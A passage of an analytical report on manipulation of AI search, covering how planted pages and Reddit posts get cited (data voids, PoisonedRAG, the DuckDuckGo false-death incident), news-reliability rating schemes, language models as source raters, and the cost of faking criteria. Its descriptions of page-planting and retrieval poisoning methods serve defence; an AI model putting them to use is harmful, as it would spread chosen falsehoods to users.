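# News-site reliability criteria as a filter for AI search, and which of them are hard to fake

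## How AI search uses web pages, and what a manipulator controls

An AI search system runs web searches for a user's question and has a language model write an answer from the pages it finds, usually with citations. Examples include ChatGPT's web search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. A conventional search engine gives users a ranked list of links to compare, whereas an AI search system chooses and compares the sources out of the user's sight.

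Anyone can publish a web page and try to get AI search to find and repeat it. A manipulator is anyone who publishes or alters web pages so that AI search will repeat a chosen claim. Examples include a political campaign or a seller promoting a product. Journalists, librarians and rating organisations have for years judged news sites by authorship, professional standards, sourcing, record of accuracy, reputation and political alignment. An AI search system could use the same criteria to exclude some pages and rank others lower. How well this would work depends on how easily a manipulator can satisfy each criterion without deserving to. It also depends on how pages get into answers, because a manipulator has a lot of power at some steps of that process and almost none at others.

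### From a question to an answer

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotechnology researcher who asks ChatGPT for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8.

An AI system may answer without searching the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. When a model answers only from its training, a page published last week cannot affect the answer.

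If the system does search, it rewrites the question first. For the CCR8 question, ChatGPT might send a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after looking at the results, a narrower one about a single drug candidate. In a guide for website owners, Google calls a batch of related searches that the model issues at once "query fan-out". A question about how to fix a weedy lawn may lead to searches for herbicides, chemical-free methods and prevention. Amani and colleagues also studied conversations donated by 613 chatbot users, and counted an average of 1.8 searches per prompt for Claude and 4.6 for Grok. Later searches took more of their wording from the results of earlier ones, so a page found in the first round can affect what the system searches for in the second.

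Each search goes to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets (short extracts). The lists are short compared with those of ordinary web search. ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 addresses per prompt and DeepSeek's about 14. The chatbots' search engines also returned different sites. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and Grok but did not appear in Claude's.

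The system then reads what it has found, which can include the full text of a page as well as its title and snippet. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) describes this stage formally. The system condenses each source in the retrieved set *S* into a summary, and the model writes an answer of *k* sentences from the summaries. Each sentence *i* has a set of citations *Cᵢ*, which is a subset of *S* and can be empty.

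In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited 13% of the addresses its searches returned, Claude 20% and DeepSeek 34%. Across the donated conversations and the controlled tests, between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had support in a page that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. Some of those claims may have come from training instead, so the figures probably overstate how much the answers drew on uncited pages. Even so, a reliability check has to cover everything the model reads, not just the pages it cites.

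### Retrieval and generation

A planted page must meet two conditions before it changes an answer, which Mochizuki and Noguchi call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. It meets the first if it ranks high enough in the search results for the system to fetch it, and the second if the model then uses it to write the answer.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, divide the outcomes further. A page is *cited* if the answer contains both its content and a link to it, *used* if the content appears without a link, *listed* if only the link appears, and *absent* otherwise. A listed page has met the retrieval condition but not the generation condition, while a used page has met both but gives the reader no link to check.

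Search-engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of getting pages to rank higher in search results, works on the retrieval condition. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or altering pages so that AI search cites them more, and research on it mostly concerns the generation condition. Aggarwal and colleagues, who coined the term, studied how a page's wording and structure affect its share of the answer. Guerra and colleagues report one result from that study, in which adding citations to a page in fifth place raised its presence in answers by up to 115%. Wang Dingtao, who follows the business for an industry alliance in Beijing, told the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) that SEO is a competition for position in the search results, while GEO is a competition for the rate of appearance in AI answers.

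SEO and GEO overlap more than their definitions suggest, because companies that sell GEO also plan where to publish, which affects retrieval. According to Google's guide, ordinary SEO still matters for AI answers because Google's AI features draw on its core ranking systems and can show only pages in its search index. Google also tells site owners that they don't need to rewrite their text for AI. It has an obvious interest in discouraging people from gaming its answers, and Guerra and colleagues did identify five features of page text that significantly raised retrieval and citation by language models. But Google is right that the search engine must return a page before its wording can help.

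In June 2026, Search Assist, the AI answer feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, told users that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). Reporters traced the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit group where users had made it up on purpose. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and fixed the result. A reader who glanced at the answer's sources would have seen a major broadcaster among them.

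OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) classifies the episode as data poisoning, a term that often means tampering with a model's training data. The false story more likely reached the answer through retrieval, because the invented death was dated 7 June, the answer was circulating by 25 June, and it linked to the pages it relied on. In the Beijing Youth Daily, Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also urged distinguishing manipulation of training data from manipulation of retrieval. He compared the latter to giving the model a doctored reference room while leaving its "beliefs" unchanged.

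AI search does not repeat every falsehood published online. When NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tried false narratives on a range of products, chatbots mostly debunked them, and the AI summaries above search results did so less often. Google's summaries debunked the narratives most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's failed to most of the time. Known propaganda is probably easier to debunk than a newly invented falsehood, because journalists have often answered it already and the model can compare their accurate pages with the false ones.

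### Closed collections and the open web

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model together with the question. AI search is one application of RAG, but much of the early work on RAG assumed a fixed collection of documents that the developers had chosen and that outsiders could not edit.

In an attack they named PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues showed that a small amount of malicious text in the collection such a system searches could make it give the attacker's answer to a chosen question. They targeted questions with a single correct answer, such as who runs OpenAI, for which a planted document might name Tim Cook. Mochizuki and Noguchi review later experiments that included both true and false documents. The systems tended to favour the claim supported by more documents, but the other claim could still appear in the answer.

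The owner of a closed collection can vet each document before adding it, and an attacker's main difficulty is getting past that check. The web has no such check, so Mochizuki and Noguchi assume that malicious content is always present in what AI search draws on. Because nobody can keep it out of the database, the defender has to keep even a small amount of it out of the answers. News-site criteria would, in effect, provide part of the missing check.

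### What a manipulator controls

Researchers usually model the manipulator as an ordinary publisher with no inside access. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the manipulator can register accounts on public platforms and post through the normal forms, but cannot alter the search index, the model's weights, the ranking rules or the training data. In Guerra and colleagues' model, the attacker chooses a topic, a site to host the page and how to write it, but not the user's exact words or which AI system the user consults.

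A manipulator of this kind has complete control over their own websites, including the visible text and the metadata (machine-readable labels that give a page's author, date and description). They have partial control over open platforms such as Reddit, where they can post but moderators can delete their posts. They usually have no control over what an established newspaper or a government department publishes. Mochizuki and Noguchi grade publishers by what they call the content-injection barrier, which is how hard it is to place arbitrary content with a given kind of publisher.

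A manipulator who fully controls a page still can't control whether anyone retrieves it. Liu and colleagues invented a concept with no previous trace on the web and posted about it on platforms that AI search already cited often. Within seven days, 8 of the 10 AI search systems they measured had cited the posts. The posts also contained distinctive names, phrases and figures as markers, and in the strongest case 65.7% of later answers repeated them, which shows that the models were using the text as well as linking to it. In a companion test on topics with little competing material, the researchers posted on a self-hosted WordPress site, which they controlled more fully than the platforms. Those posts went uncited for the whole week, even after there were 40 of them.

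Guerra and colleagues got a less comforting result for self-owned sites. They published one page on each of 56 data voids, which are topics with little or no reliable content, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro questions containing the relevant terms. The page was cited, used or listed in 31% of all conditions. The rate was 42% for pages on old, established domains or on new domains that the researchers had submitted for indexing by hand. Both rates can include answers that mention a page without endorsing it, but only 27% of the cited or used content came with a warning. Indexing may explain the difference from the WordPress result, since a search engine can take more than a week to discover a new site that nobody has submitted.

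<br>

A manipulator can get around some of these limits with money or time. They can buy an old domain, although Guerra and colleagues note that old domains are scarcer and more expensive than new ones. They also don't always need their own page. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reported research in which a 13-word snippet on a site with user-written content, such as Reddit or Wikipedia, often changed what AI agents recommended. Manipulators still can't control the ranking algorithm, and its owners respond to manipulation. For example, Google has clarified that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (2026).

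### Judging the page and judging the source

Reading a page closely is an unreliable way to catch a bad one, because its author controls all the text. The five text features that Guerra and colleagues linked to retrieval and citation were accurate technical terms, an early summary, inline citations, statistics and safety guidance. Honest, careful writers use all of them, but dishonest writers can too, so a filter that rewards signs of care in the text will also reward carefully written deception.

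Mochizuki and Noguchi discuss two defences that researchers have built at the level of the page. TrustRAG groups the retrieved documents by similarity and compares them with the model's existing knowledge to remove malicious ones. AuthGR scores a page's text together with a screenshot that shows its layout, design and density of advertising. Mochizuki and Noguchi object that a manipulator can tune a page to any score that depends on its content. They point to Doppelganger, an influence operation, reported on by EU DisinfoLab, that created more than 700 fake news sites by imitating the designs of real ones. A screenshot cannot distinguish a good copy from the original. The objection has less force against TrustRAG, which does not judge a page's appearance, but a model's existing knowledge is little help in checking very recent news or newly invented products.

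The alternative is to assess the publisher by asking who owns the site, how long it has existed, how often it has been wrong and what others think of it. A source rating judges the reliability of a whole site in this way, whereas a page-level check covers one text. Its advantage is that a manipulator controls only some of the evidence. They can still write the site's bylines, "About" page and corrections policy as freely as the article itself.

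Operators of AI search already judge sources to some degree. Google says AI Overviews have a higher bar for reliable sources on queries it calls "Your Money or Your Life", where the quality of information is critical. OpenAI says on its help page that it uses ranking factors meant to favour reliable information, but doesn't name them. Amani and colleagues found that the domains chatbots cite rank higher in Tranco than the domains their searches return, and read this as a preference for authoritative sources. But Tranco ranks domains by popularity, which a site like Reddit can have without being authoritative.

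Source ratings are also imprecise. A good newspaper prints errors, and an obscure site may be the only one that covered a town council meeting. The problem is worse on open platforms, because users, not the site, write the posts. A single rating for reddit.com would apply to both an engineer's answer about a boiler and the rabies story from r/poisonai.

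## What news-rating schemes measure and how far they agree

Several organisations publish ratings of news sources, and an AI search company could license one of these schemes or rate sites itself using similar methods. The schemes differ in what they look at, who does the judging and how many sites they cover, and these differences affect how well they would work as a filter.

### NewsGuard's criteria and weights

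NewsGuard is a New York company whose journalists have scored news and information sites from 0 to 100 since 2018. The April 2026 version of NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria:

| Criterion | Group | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | Credibility | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | Credibility | 18 |
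| Has effective practices for correcting errors | Credibility | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | Credibility | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | Credibility | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | Transparency | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | Transparency | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | Transparency | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical details | Transparency | 5 |

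The credibility criteria add up to 75 points and the transparency criteria to 25. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none. NewsGuard concedes that this can make the scores less precise, but says partial credit isn't feasible when people have to rate thousands of sites. A site also gets full points for any criterion that doesn't apply to it, so a site without advertising gets the 7.5 points for the ad-labelling criterion.

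A NewsGuard analyst assesses each site and drafts a "Nutrition Label", which explains the score and gives examples. If the site seems to fail a criterion, NewsGuard asks the publisher for comment. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the label.

NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60, and many researchers use the same cut-off. A site can't reach 60 through disclosures alone, since the four transparency criteria are worth only 25 points. But a site that fails the two heaviest criteria, on false content and responsible reporting, and passes the other seven gets exactly 60. Few sites are likely to have this combination, because one that often publishes falsehoods will usually fail on headlines or corrections too. NewsGuard's own chatbot uses the score but also excludes any source that promotes provably false claims.

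### Other schemes

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is a website that Dave Van Zandt owns and runs from North Carolina. It gives each source one score for political bias and another for factual reporting. According to MBFC's *Methodology*, the factual score is a weighted average of failed fact checks (40%), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). Each part is scored from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst. For example, a source with scores of 4, 6, 7 and 6 gets 5.45, which counts as "Mixed". Reviewers must look at at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories, and Van Zandt has the final say.

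Ad Fontes Media rates individual articles and programmes, then averages their scores to rate the source as a whole. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, by Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, explains that at least three analysts rate each piece, with equal numbers who identify as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. The analysts score reliability from 0 to 64 and political bias from −42 to +42. The average gives extra weight to unreliable and strongly biased pieces, but the company keeps the exact weights secret.

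AllSides rates political bias, not accuracy. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated ("perennial sources") and record the consensus on each. The Trust Project asks its member sites to publish standard disclosures about their journalism. The Journalism Trust Initiative, which Reporters Without Borders launched, sets a standard for how a newsroom should run, and outside auditors can certify that a publisher meets it.

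| Scheme | What it measures | Who judges | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Credibility and transparency | Staff journalists and editors | Site |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | Factual reporting and political bias | Contributors, with the owner deciding | Site |
| Ad Fontes Media | Reliability and political bias | Politically mixed panels of analysts | Article or episode, averaged for the source |
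| AllSides | Political bias | Members of the public and a politically mixed editorial panel | Outlet |
| Wikipedia's perennial sources list | Reliability as a reference | Volunteer editors, through discussion | Source, sometimes divided by topic |
| Trust Project | Disclosures about policies, authors and methods | The project, which reviews its members | Site |
| Journalism Trust Initiative | Editorial processes and transparency | The publisher, then an outside auditor | Publisher |

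### Five families of criteria

Researchers who try to automate these judgements call each piece of evidence a credibility signal. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 175 papers and found no agreed list of signals or way of sorting them. Grouping the criteria by the kind of evidence they use helps show how easily a manipulator could satisfy them.

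The first family is authorship and declared standards, which includes bylines, named editors, published policies, and labels that separate advertising and opinion from news. The second is sourcing, the evidence that articles give for their claims. The third is the site's record of accuracy, which includes false stories, failed fact checks, misleading headlines and corrections. The fourth is reputation, or what other people think of the site, as shown by links, popularity or the consensus of Wikipedia's editors. The last is the site's political alignment and who owns and funds it.

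Sorted this way, NewsGuard gives 44.5 points for accuracy, 30 for authorship and declared standards, 18 for sourcing and 7.5 for ownership. The division is rough. The criterion on news and opinion, for instance, could also go under political alignment, because it requires sites to disclose any point of view they advance. NewsGuard gives no points for reputation. MBFC does, in a separate credibility rating that gives up to 3 of its 10 points for a site's traffic and age.

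### Agreement between schemes

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings that together covered 11,520 domains. NewsGuard had rated 8,178 of them, MBFC 3,216, Ad Fontes 283, and a group of eight professional fact-checkers 60. The other two sets were a compilation of earlier lists, with 4,767 domains, and the Iffy index of 1,388 unreliable sites.

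Lin and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each pair of sets of ratings, which is 1 if two raters put sites in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Lin and colleagues describe this as substantial agreement, but the lowest correlations are weak and some of the comparisons involved few sites. NewsGuard and the fact-checkers, for example, had only 44 domains in common, compared with 1,691 for NewsGuard and MBFC.

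Lin and colleagues scored every domain on the Iffy index as 0 and every domain missing from it as 1, which may have lowered some of the correlations. As a result, whatdoesitmean.com got a 1 in the Iffy set, even though it got 0 from the fact-checkers and 0.11 from MBFC on the same scale. Other disagreements don't come from this scoring. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, got 0.75 from MBFC and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. Scores for Fox News were closer together, ranging from 0.48 to 0.61 across NewsGuard, MBFC, Ad Fontes and the fact-checkers.

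Two schemes can rank sites in much the same order and still disagree about which ones to exclude. A cut-off of 0.60 would exclude 80% of the domains the fact-checkers rated, but only 29% of those Ad Fontes rated. Part of this gap comes from the choice of sites, since 40 of the 60 sites the fact-checkers rated were hyperpartisan or published fake news.

*A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022) compares NewsGuard's ratings of 31 Italian outlets with those of the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that assesses how likely a site is to carry disinformation. The researchers had rated the outlets for the Index themselves. The two schemes agreed on 24 outlets, passing 20 and failing 4. The other 7 passed NewsGuard's assessment but failed the Index's.

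The two schemes agreed on 77% of the outlets, but because both passed most outlets, they would have agreed on about 61% even if each had assigned the same number of passes and fails at random. The choice between them would make a big difference to a search filter, which would exclude 11 of the outlets under the Index and 4 under NewsGuard.

Pratelli and Petrocchi also matched up the two schemes' individual criteria. For criteria about the articles, agreement was 97% on bias and 94% on the accuracy of headlines. It was only 23% on editorial independence and on procedures to ensure accuracy, and 19% on disclosure of funding. This is surprising because checking whether a site discloses its funding should be easier than judging whether an article is biased. The researchers suggest that the matched criteria often overlapped only in part, that the raters had different backgrounds, and that the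 raters visited the sites at different times.

### Agreement and accuracy

When raters with different methods produce similar rankings, they are probably detecting something real about the sites, though it might not be accuracy. The raters could share the same biases or use the same evidence. For example, the Iffy index takes its entries from MBFC's low-credibility ratings, so the two are not independent. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining the ratings would not remove a bias common to all the raters.

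To combine the sets of ratings, Lin and colleagues used machine learning to estimate the missing ratings, then extracted the main pattern the sets shared. This pattern accounted for 68% of the variation. But they had produced several versions of the estimates and chosen the one with the highest average correlation between raters, which biases the result towards agreement. The correlations between the original ratings are therefore better evidence of how far the raters agree.

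Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* that agreement among raters doesn't show that their ratings are accurate. In their view, raters agree because they have absorbed the same conventional political ideas, and researchers trust the results because the results look familiar. They also object that MBFC doesn't explain its weights and that it lowers sources' factual-reporting scores for being one-sided, which assumes that centrist reporting is more factual. MBFC also introduced a new scoring system in 2025, so older and newer ratings may not be comparable.

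These are good reasons to be careful with MBFC, but they don't show that it is wrong about which sites are accurate. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues didn't check the accuracy of any articles. Their explanation for the agreement also fits NewsGuard less well than the other schemes. They say that MBFC, Ad Fontes and NewsGuard all aim for neutrality by sampling average people, but NewsGuard uses trained journalists, who have to document the false claims they find.

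One rater's mistakes can spread to the research and tools that use its ratings. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues found MBFC in 372 research papers. Of the 32 most cited, 8 were about developing methods for detecting misinformation, so MBFC's judgements may end up in automated tools. Lin and colleagues' combined ratings also include MBFC's judgements, and other researchers have since used those combined ratings to test language models.

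A more direct test of the ratings would be to have people check claims in articles from high- and low-rated sites without knowing where the articles came from. Comparing one set of ratings with another can't replace this test. The result would still apply only to sites as a whole. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on Twitter, uses NewsGuard's scores but stresses that they don't measure the accuracy of individual articles.

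For now, ratings are probably most useful at the extremes. Lin and colleagues' combined ratings put Reuters at the top and Natural News at the bottom, and few raters would dispute either placement. The choice of scheme matters much more for sites like Breitbart, which got about 0.5 from NewsGuard, MBFC and Ad Fontes, 0.18 from the fact-checkers and 0 from the compilation of earlier lists.

### Unrated sites

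A rating scheme can't help filter sites that haven't been rated. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* reports coverage of more than 35,000 sources, including those on social media, television and podcast platforms. NewsGuard says its chatbot uses an inventory of more than 12,000 news and information sites. MBFC's data covers 9,365 sources, while Ad Fontes has fully rated content from 2,952 web and print sources.

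NewsGuard also says that the publishers it rates account for over 95% of online engagement with news. That is close to complete coverage for a browser extension that labels the sites people visit, but AI search retrieves pages that match a query, and the best match for an obscure query may be a site that hardly anyone visits. Some of the pages that Guerra and colleagues planted were on newly registered domains, which no rater would have had time to assess. Even well-known outlets can be missing. When the Global Disinformation Index chose 34 outlets to represent the Italian news market, NewsGuard had not rated 3 of them.

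The ratings also don't cover open platforms. NewsGuard describes sites that mainly host users' posts but doesn't score them, and Lin and colleagues left youtube.com, medium.com, wordpress.com and nine other domains out of their analysis because they aren't normally considered news sites. A filter based on these ratings would therefore have no scores for Reddit and YouTube, which supply much of what ChatGPT and Grok find.

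The operator of an AI search system therefore needs a rule for unrated sites. If it excludes them, it loses specialist blogs, small local newspapers and most new publications. If it lets them through, a manipulator can get past the filter by registering a new domain. Giving them a middling score is a compromise, but a new domain would still score higher than a badly rated site, so the owner of a discredited site would have a reason to start again under another name.

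Combining lists fills some of the gaps. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combines lists of between 13 and 11,519 domains from raters who have committed to being non-partisan. But raters tend to start with popular sites, so their lists probably miss many of the same obscure ones. Hiring more people would only partly solve this, because anyone can create sites much faster than journalists can review them.

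### Language models as raters

A language model can rate a site in seconds, so it might cover sites that people haven't rated. Yang and Menczer tested this idea in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023). In February 2025 they updated the study with results for nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. All nine date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

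Yang and Menczer took the domains in Lin and colleagues' combined ratings and removed those missing from Tranco's popularity ranking, many of which were no longer active. This left 7,523. They gave each model the domain name and asked for a short explanation and a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no information about the site. The models couldn't look anything up or read the site's pages, so the test measured what they had learned in training.

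The average rank correlation between the models and the human experts was 0.50 on the 3,077 sites that every model rated, with individual models ranging from 0.45 to 0.55. The combined expert ratings include many machine-learning estimates, and errors in those would have lowered the correlation, so the models may be somewhat better than these figures suggest.

The models agreed with each other much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.79. Yang and Menczer attribute this to the models summarising descriptions of news outlets from their training data, much of which they probably share. Averaging several models' ratings would therefore be less useful than averaging ratings from several independent people.

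The models were more likely to rate popular sites than obscure ones. Within each company's range, larger models more often labelled a site unknown instead of rating it, while smaller models made more mistakes. Yang and Menczer checked 200 sites by hand and found that some models rated sites they had failed to identify, and others confused one organisation with another. Five of the nine models misidentified aldf.com, the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, as the Animal Legal Defense Fund's site. For a search filter, a missing rating is better than a mistake like this, because the operator can see that it is missing. But the models most often left obscure sites unrated, and those sites are also the least likely to have human ratings.

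To measure political lean in the models' ratings, Yang and Menczer used 2,683 sites for which other researchers had estimated whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share them on Twitter. They subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's and compared the differences for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. Seven of the nine models, all except GPT-4 and o1-mini, favoured left-leaning sites by a statistically significant margin. This result depends on treating the experts' ratings as neutral, which some of the raters' critics dispute. If those ratings favour the left, the models lean further left than the study found.

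The models' political lean was also easy to change. When Yang and Menczer told the models to identify as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning sites. Telling them to identify as Independents brought their ratings closer to the experts' than the default instructions did, and removed any significant lean in five of them. An operator that used a model to rate sites would have to test the instructions it gave the model as carefully as the model.

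Later work has produced some higher figures, but on a much smaller scale. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between MBFC's factual ratings and the credibility that an image-and-text model associated with news brands. The study covered only eight brands, and the correlation's confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The model rated the Daily Mail mildly credible, while MBFC rates it low.

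Another approach is to have a model write a background report on a source, which a person can then check. In *MEDIAREF* (2026), two experts graded such reports for clarity, relevance, informativeness and how easily a reader could verify them. The reports were generally clear and relevant, but some were too vague to check. One identified a possible right-leaning bias without naming any of the right-wing views that the source favoured. GPT-5 mini got the worst grades on everything except clarity, behind the older GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this.

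Automated raters also give manipulators a new target. Yang and Menczer point out that someone could set up fake websites that review news sources, in the hope that models will train on them. Fake reviews could also fool a model that looks up a news site's reputation on the web, and the manipulator wouldn't have to wait for the next round of training.

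## How to measure what a criterion costs to fake

How well a reliability criterion would work in a filter depends on its cost of faking, which is the money, time and risk of exposure needed to satisfy it without having the quality it stands for. Most criteria in the rating schemes are harder to fake than a review site, which a manipulator can put up quickly, and easier to fake than a twenty-year record of published reporting, which nobody can build any faster. Research on job applicants, school tests and phishing sites helps estimate this cost.

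### What makes a signal informative

In economics, a signal is something people can choose to acquire and others can observe. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education as an example. One group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Getting *y* units of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *r* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

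Both groups would gain 1 from the higher wage. The less productive workers won't get the education if *r* is more than 1, and the more productive will get it if *r*/2 is less than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. If *r* is below 1, everyone gets the education and the employer learns nothing from it. Raising *r* from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the productive workers more without improving the sorting.

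By the same reasoning, a criterion separates honest news sites from manipulators only if passing it costs the honest sites less than they gain and costs the manipulators more than they gain. Spence's two groups gain the same amount, but a campaign in the last week of an election may gain far more from an AI citation than a local newspaper does. If the manipulator would gain ten times as much as the newspaper, the criterion has to cost the manipulator more than ten times what it costs the newspaper.

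Spence also describes requirements that convey nothing because everyone meets them, though failing to meet one would count against you. A privacy policy on a website is probably one of these. He contrasts signals with indices, which people can't alter. A criminal record is an index. So is a site's history of false stories, unless its owner can abandon the site and start another.

### Gaming and improvement

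Publishers who know the criteria can respond by doing better journalism or by finding ways to meet the criteria without doing so. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines gaming as a change that affects the assessor's prediction but not the quality the assessor cares about, and improvement as a change that affects both.

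Their example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute to get hired will improve. If good programmers simply contribute more, an applicant can add contributions without gaining any skill. Likewise, hiring a fact-checker probably makes a site's articles more accurate, but merely adding a fact-checker's name to the staff page doesn't.

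A criterion can encourage improvement even if it measures only a symptom of quality. Having few failed fact checks doesn't cause a site to be accurate, but the easiest way to have few may be to publish fewer falsehoods, or it may be to publish falsehoods too obscure for fact-checkers to notice. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reliably encourage improvement requires working out cause and effect. For news, that means finding out which newsroom practices make reporting more accurate.

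*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) gives the general condition from earlier work: some way of improving must be more cost-efficient than every way of gaming. This condition can hold even when each criterion is easier to fake than to earn. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the example of a student who is graded on a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 units of effective effort to each. An hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. To match an hour of studying, the student needs 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in total, so the teacher can weight the two marks to make studying the best strategy. If cheating and copying each added 5, matching an hour of studying would take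 only 4/5 of an hour, and no grading rule that rewards higher marks could get the student to study.

Careful reporting improves both a site's sourcing and its accuracy record, but a publisher who fakes these has to fake each one separately. This is a good reason to combine criteria, provided that the same honest work improves a site's results on all of them. The argument applies mainly to careless publishers, though, because a manipulator who wants to spread a false claim can't become accurate about that claim without giving up the aim.

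NewsGuard publishes its criteria partly so that any publisher can see how to get a high score. It reports that more than 2,000 sites have improved their transparency or credibility practices after dealing with its analysts. Some of these changes, such as naming an owner, are improvements in themselves, but the figure doesn't measure whether the sites' reporting became more accurate. NewsGuard does guard against gaming in its corrections criterion, which a site can fail if it corrects errors only because of NewsGuard's review.

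Keeping the criteria secret wouldn't help for long. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people can work out the rules by watching the decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders. A manipulator can work out an AI search system's criteria by asking it questions and seeing which sites it cites.

Repeated assessment is more promising. In a single test, publishers never choose to improve if improving costs more per unit than gaming. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models a series of tests in which improvements carry over from one to the next. If improving costs *c*⁺ per unit and gaming costs *c*⁻, publishers never improve when (1 − *βγ*)*c*⁺ > *c*⁻. The product *βγ* lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the publisher cares more about the future and improvements last longer. When it is 0.8, improvement can be worthwhile even if it costs almost five times as much as gaming. A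 campaign that needs its website only until polling day has little reason to care about later tests, so repeated testing would do less to change its behaviour.

### Four questions to ask about a criterion

These results suggest asking who writes the evidence for a criterion, how long that evidence takes to acquire, whether one purchase can serve many sites, and what a manipulator loses if exposed.

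A rough formula combines the answers. Suppose a manipulator runs *m* sites, spending *F* on things all the sites can share and *v* on each site separately. If the chance of exposure is *p* and the loss from it is *L* per site, the expected cost per site is *F*/*m* + *v* + *pL*. The criterion deters the manipulator if this cost exceeds the expected gain per site.

*v* can be close to zero when the site writes its own evidence, such as a byline or a corrections policy. Third-party evidence is usually harder to fake, because the manipulator has to persuade, pay or impersonate someone else. Impersonation can still be easy if nobody checks who the third party is.

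Some criteria take time to fake, and money can't always shorten the wait. An honest newspaper gets older without extra effort, but a manipulator who wants an old site has to wait, unless they can buy one that someone else has run for years.

Sharing costs between sites can make a criterion cheaper per site for a manipulator than for an honest publisher, which is the opposite of what Spence's theory requires. A local newspaper has to write an ethics policy for a single site, while an operation with 700 sites, like Doppelganger, can write one and use it on all of them. It can also reuse site designs and invented staff biographies, although each copy gives investigators another chance to spot the connection.

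The more easily a manipulator can start again, the less they lose when exposed. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model strangers who meet online and either cooperate or cheat. If people can't change their names, everyone can keep cooperating, because others will punish a cheat at the next meeting. If new names are free, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. In reality, some people also make mistakes or enjoy causing trouble. Friedman and Resnick prove that when such people are present and names are free, no arrangement produces substantially more cooperation than making newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have earned trust.

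A domain name is a cheap pseudonym, so this is an argument for ranking new, unrated sites low. Doing so also penalizes honest new publications for what manipulators do. Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. One is an entry fee, which keeps out people who have little to gain, including honest ones. The other is an identifier that each person can get only once in a given setting and that needn't reveal who they are. For news sites, an operator could attach the reputation to a verified owner instead of a domain, but someone would have to verify the owners.

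### The cheapest way past a filter

A manipulator doesn't have to satisfy every criterion, only enough of them. Suppose a filter has *n* pass-or-fail criteria. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if a site satisfies criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *wᵢ* be the points that criterion is worth. The site passes if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ* ≥ *T*,

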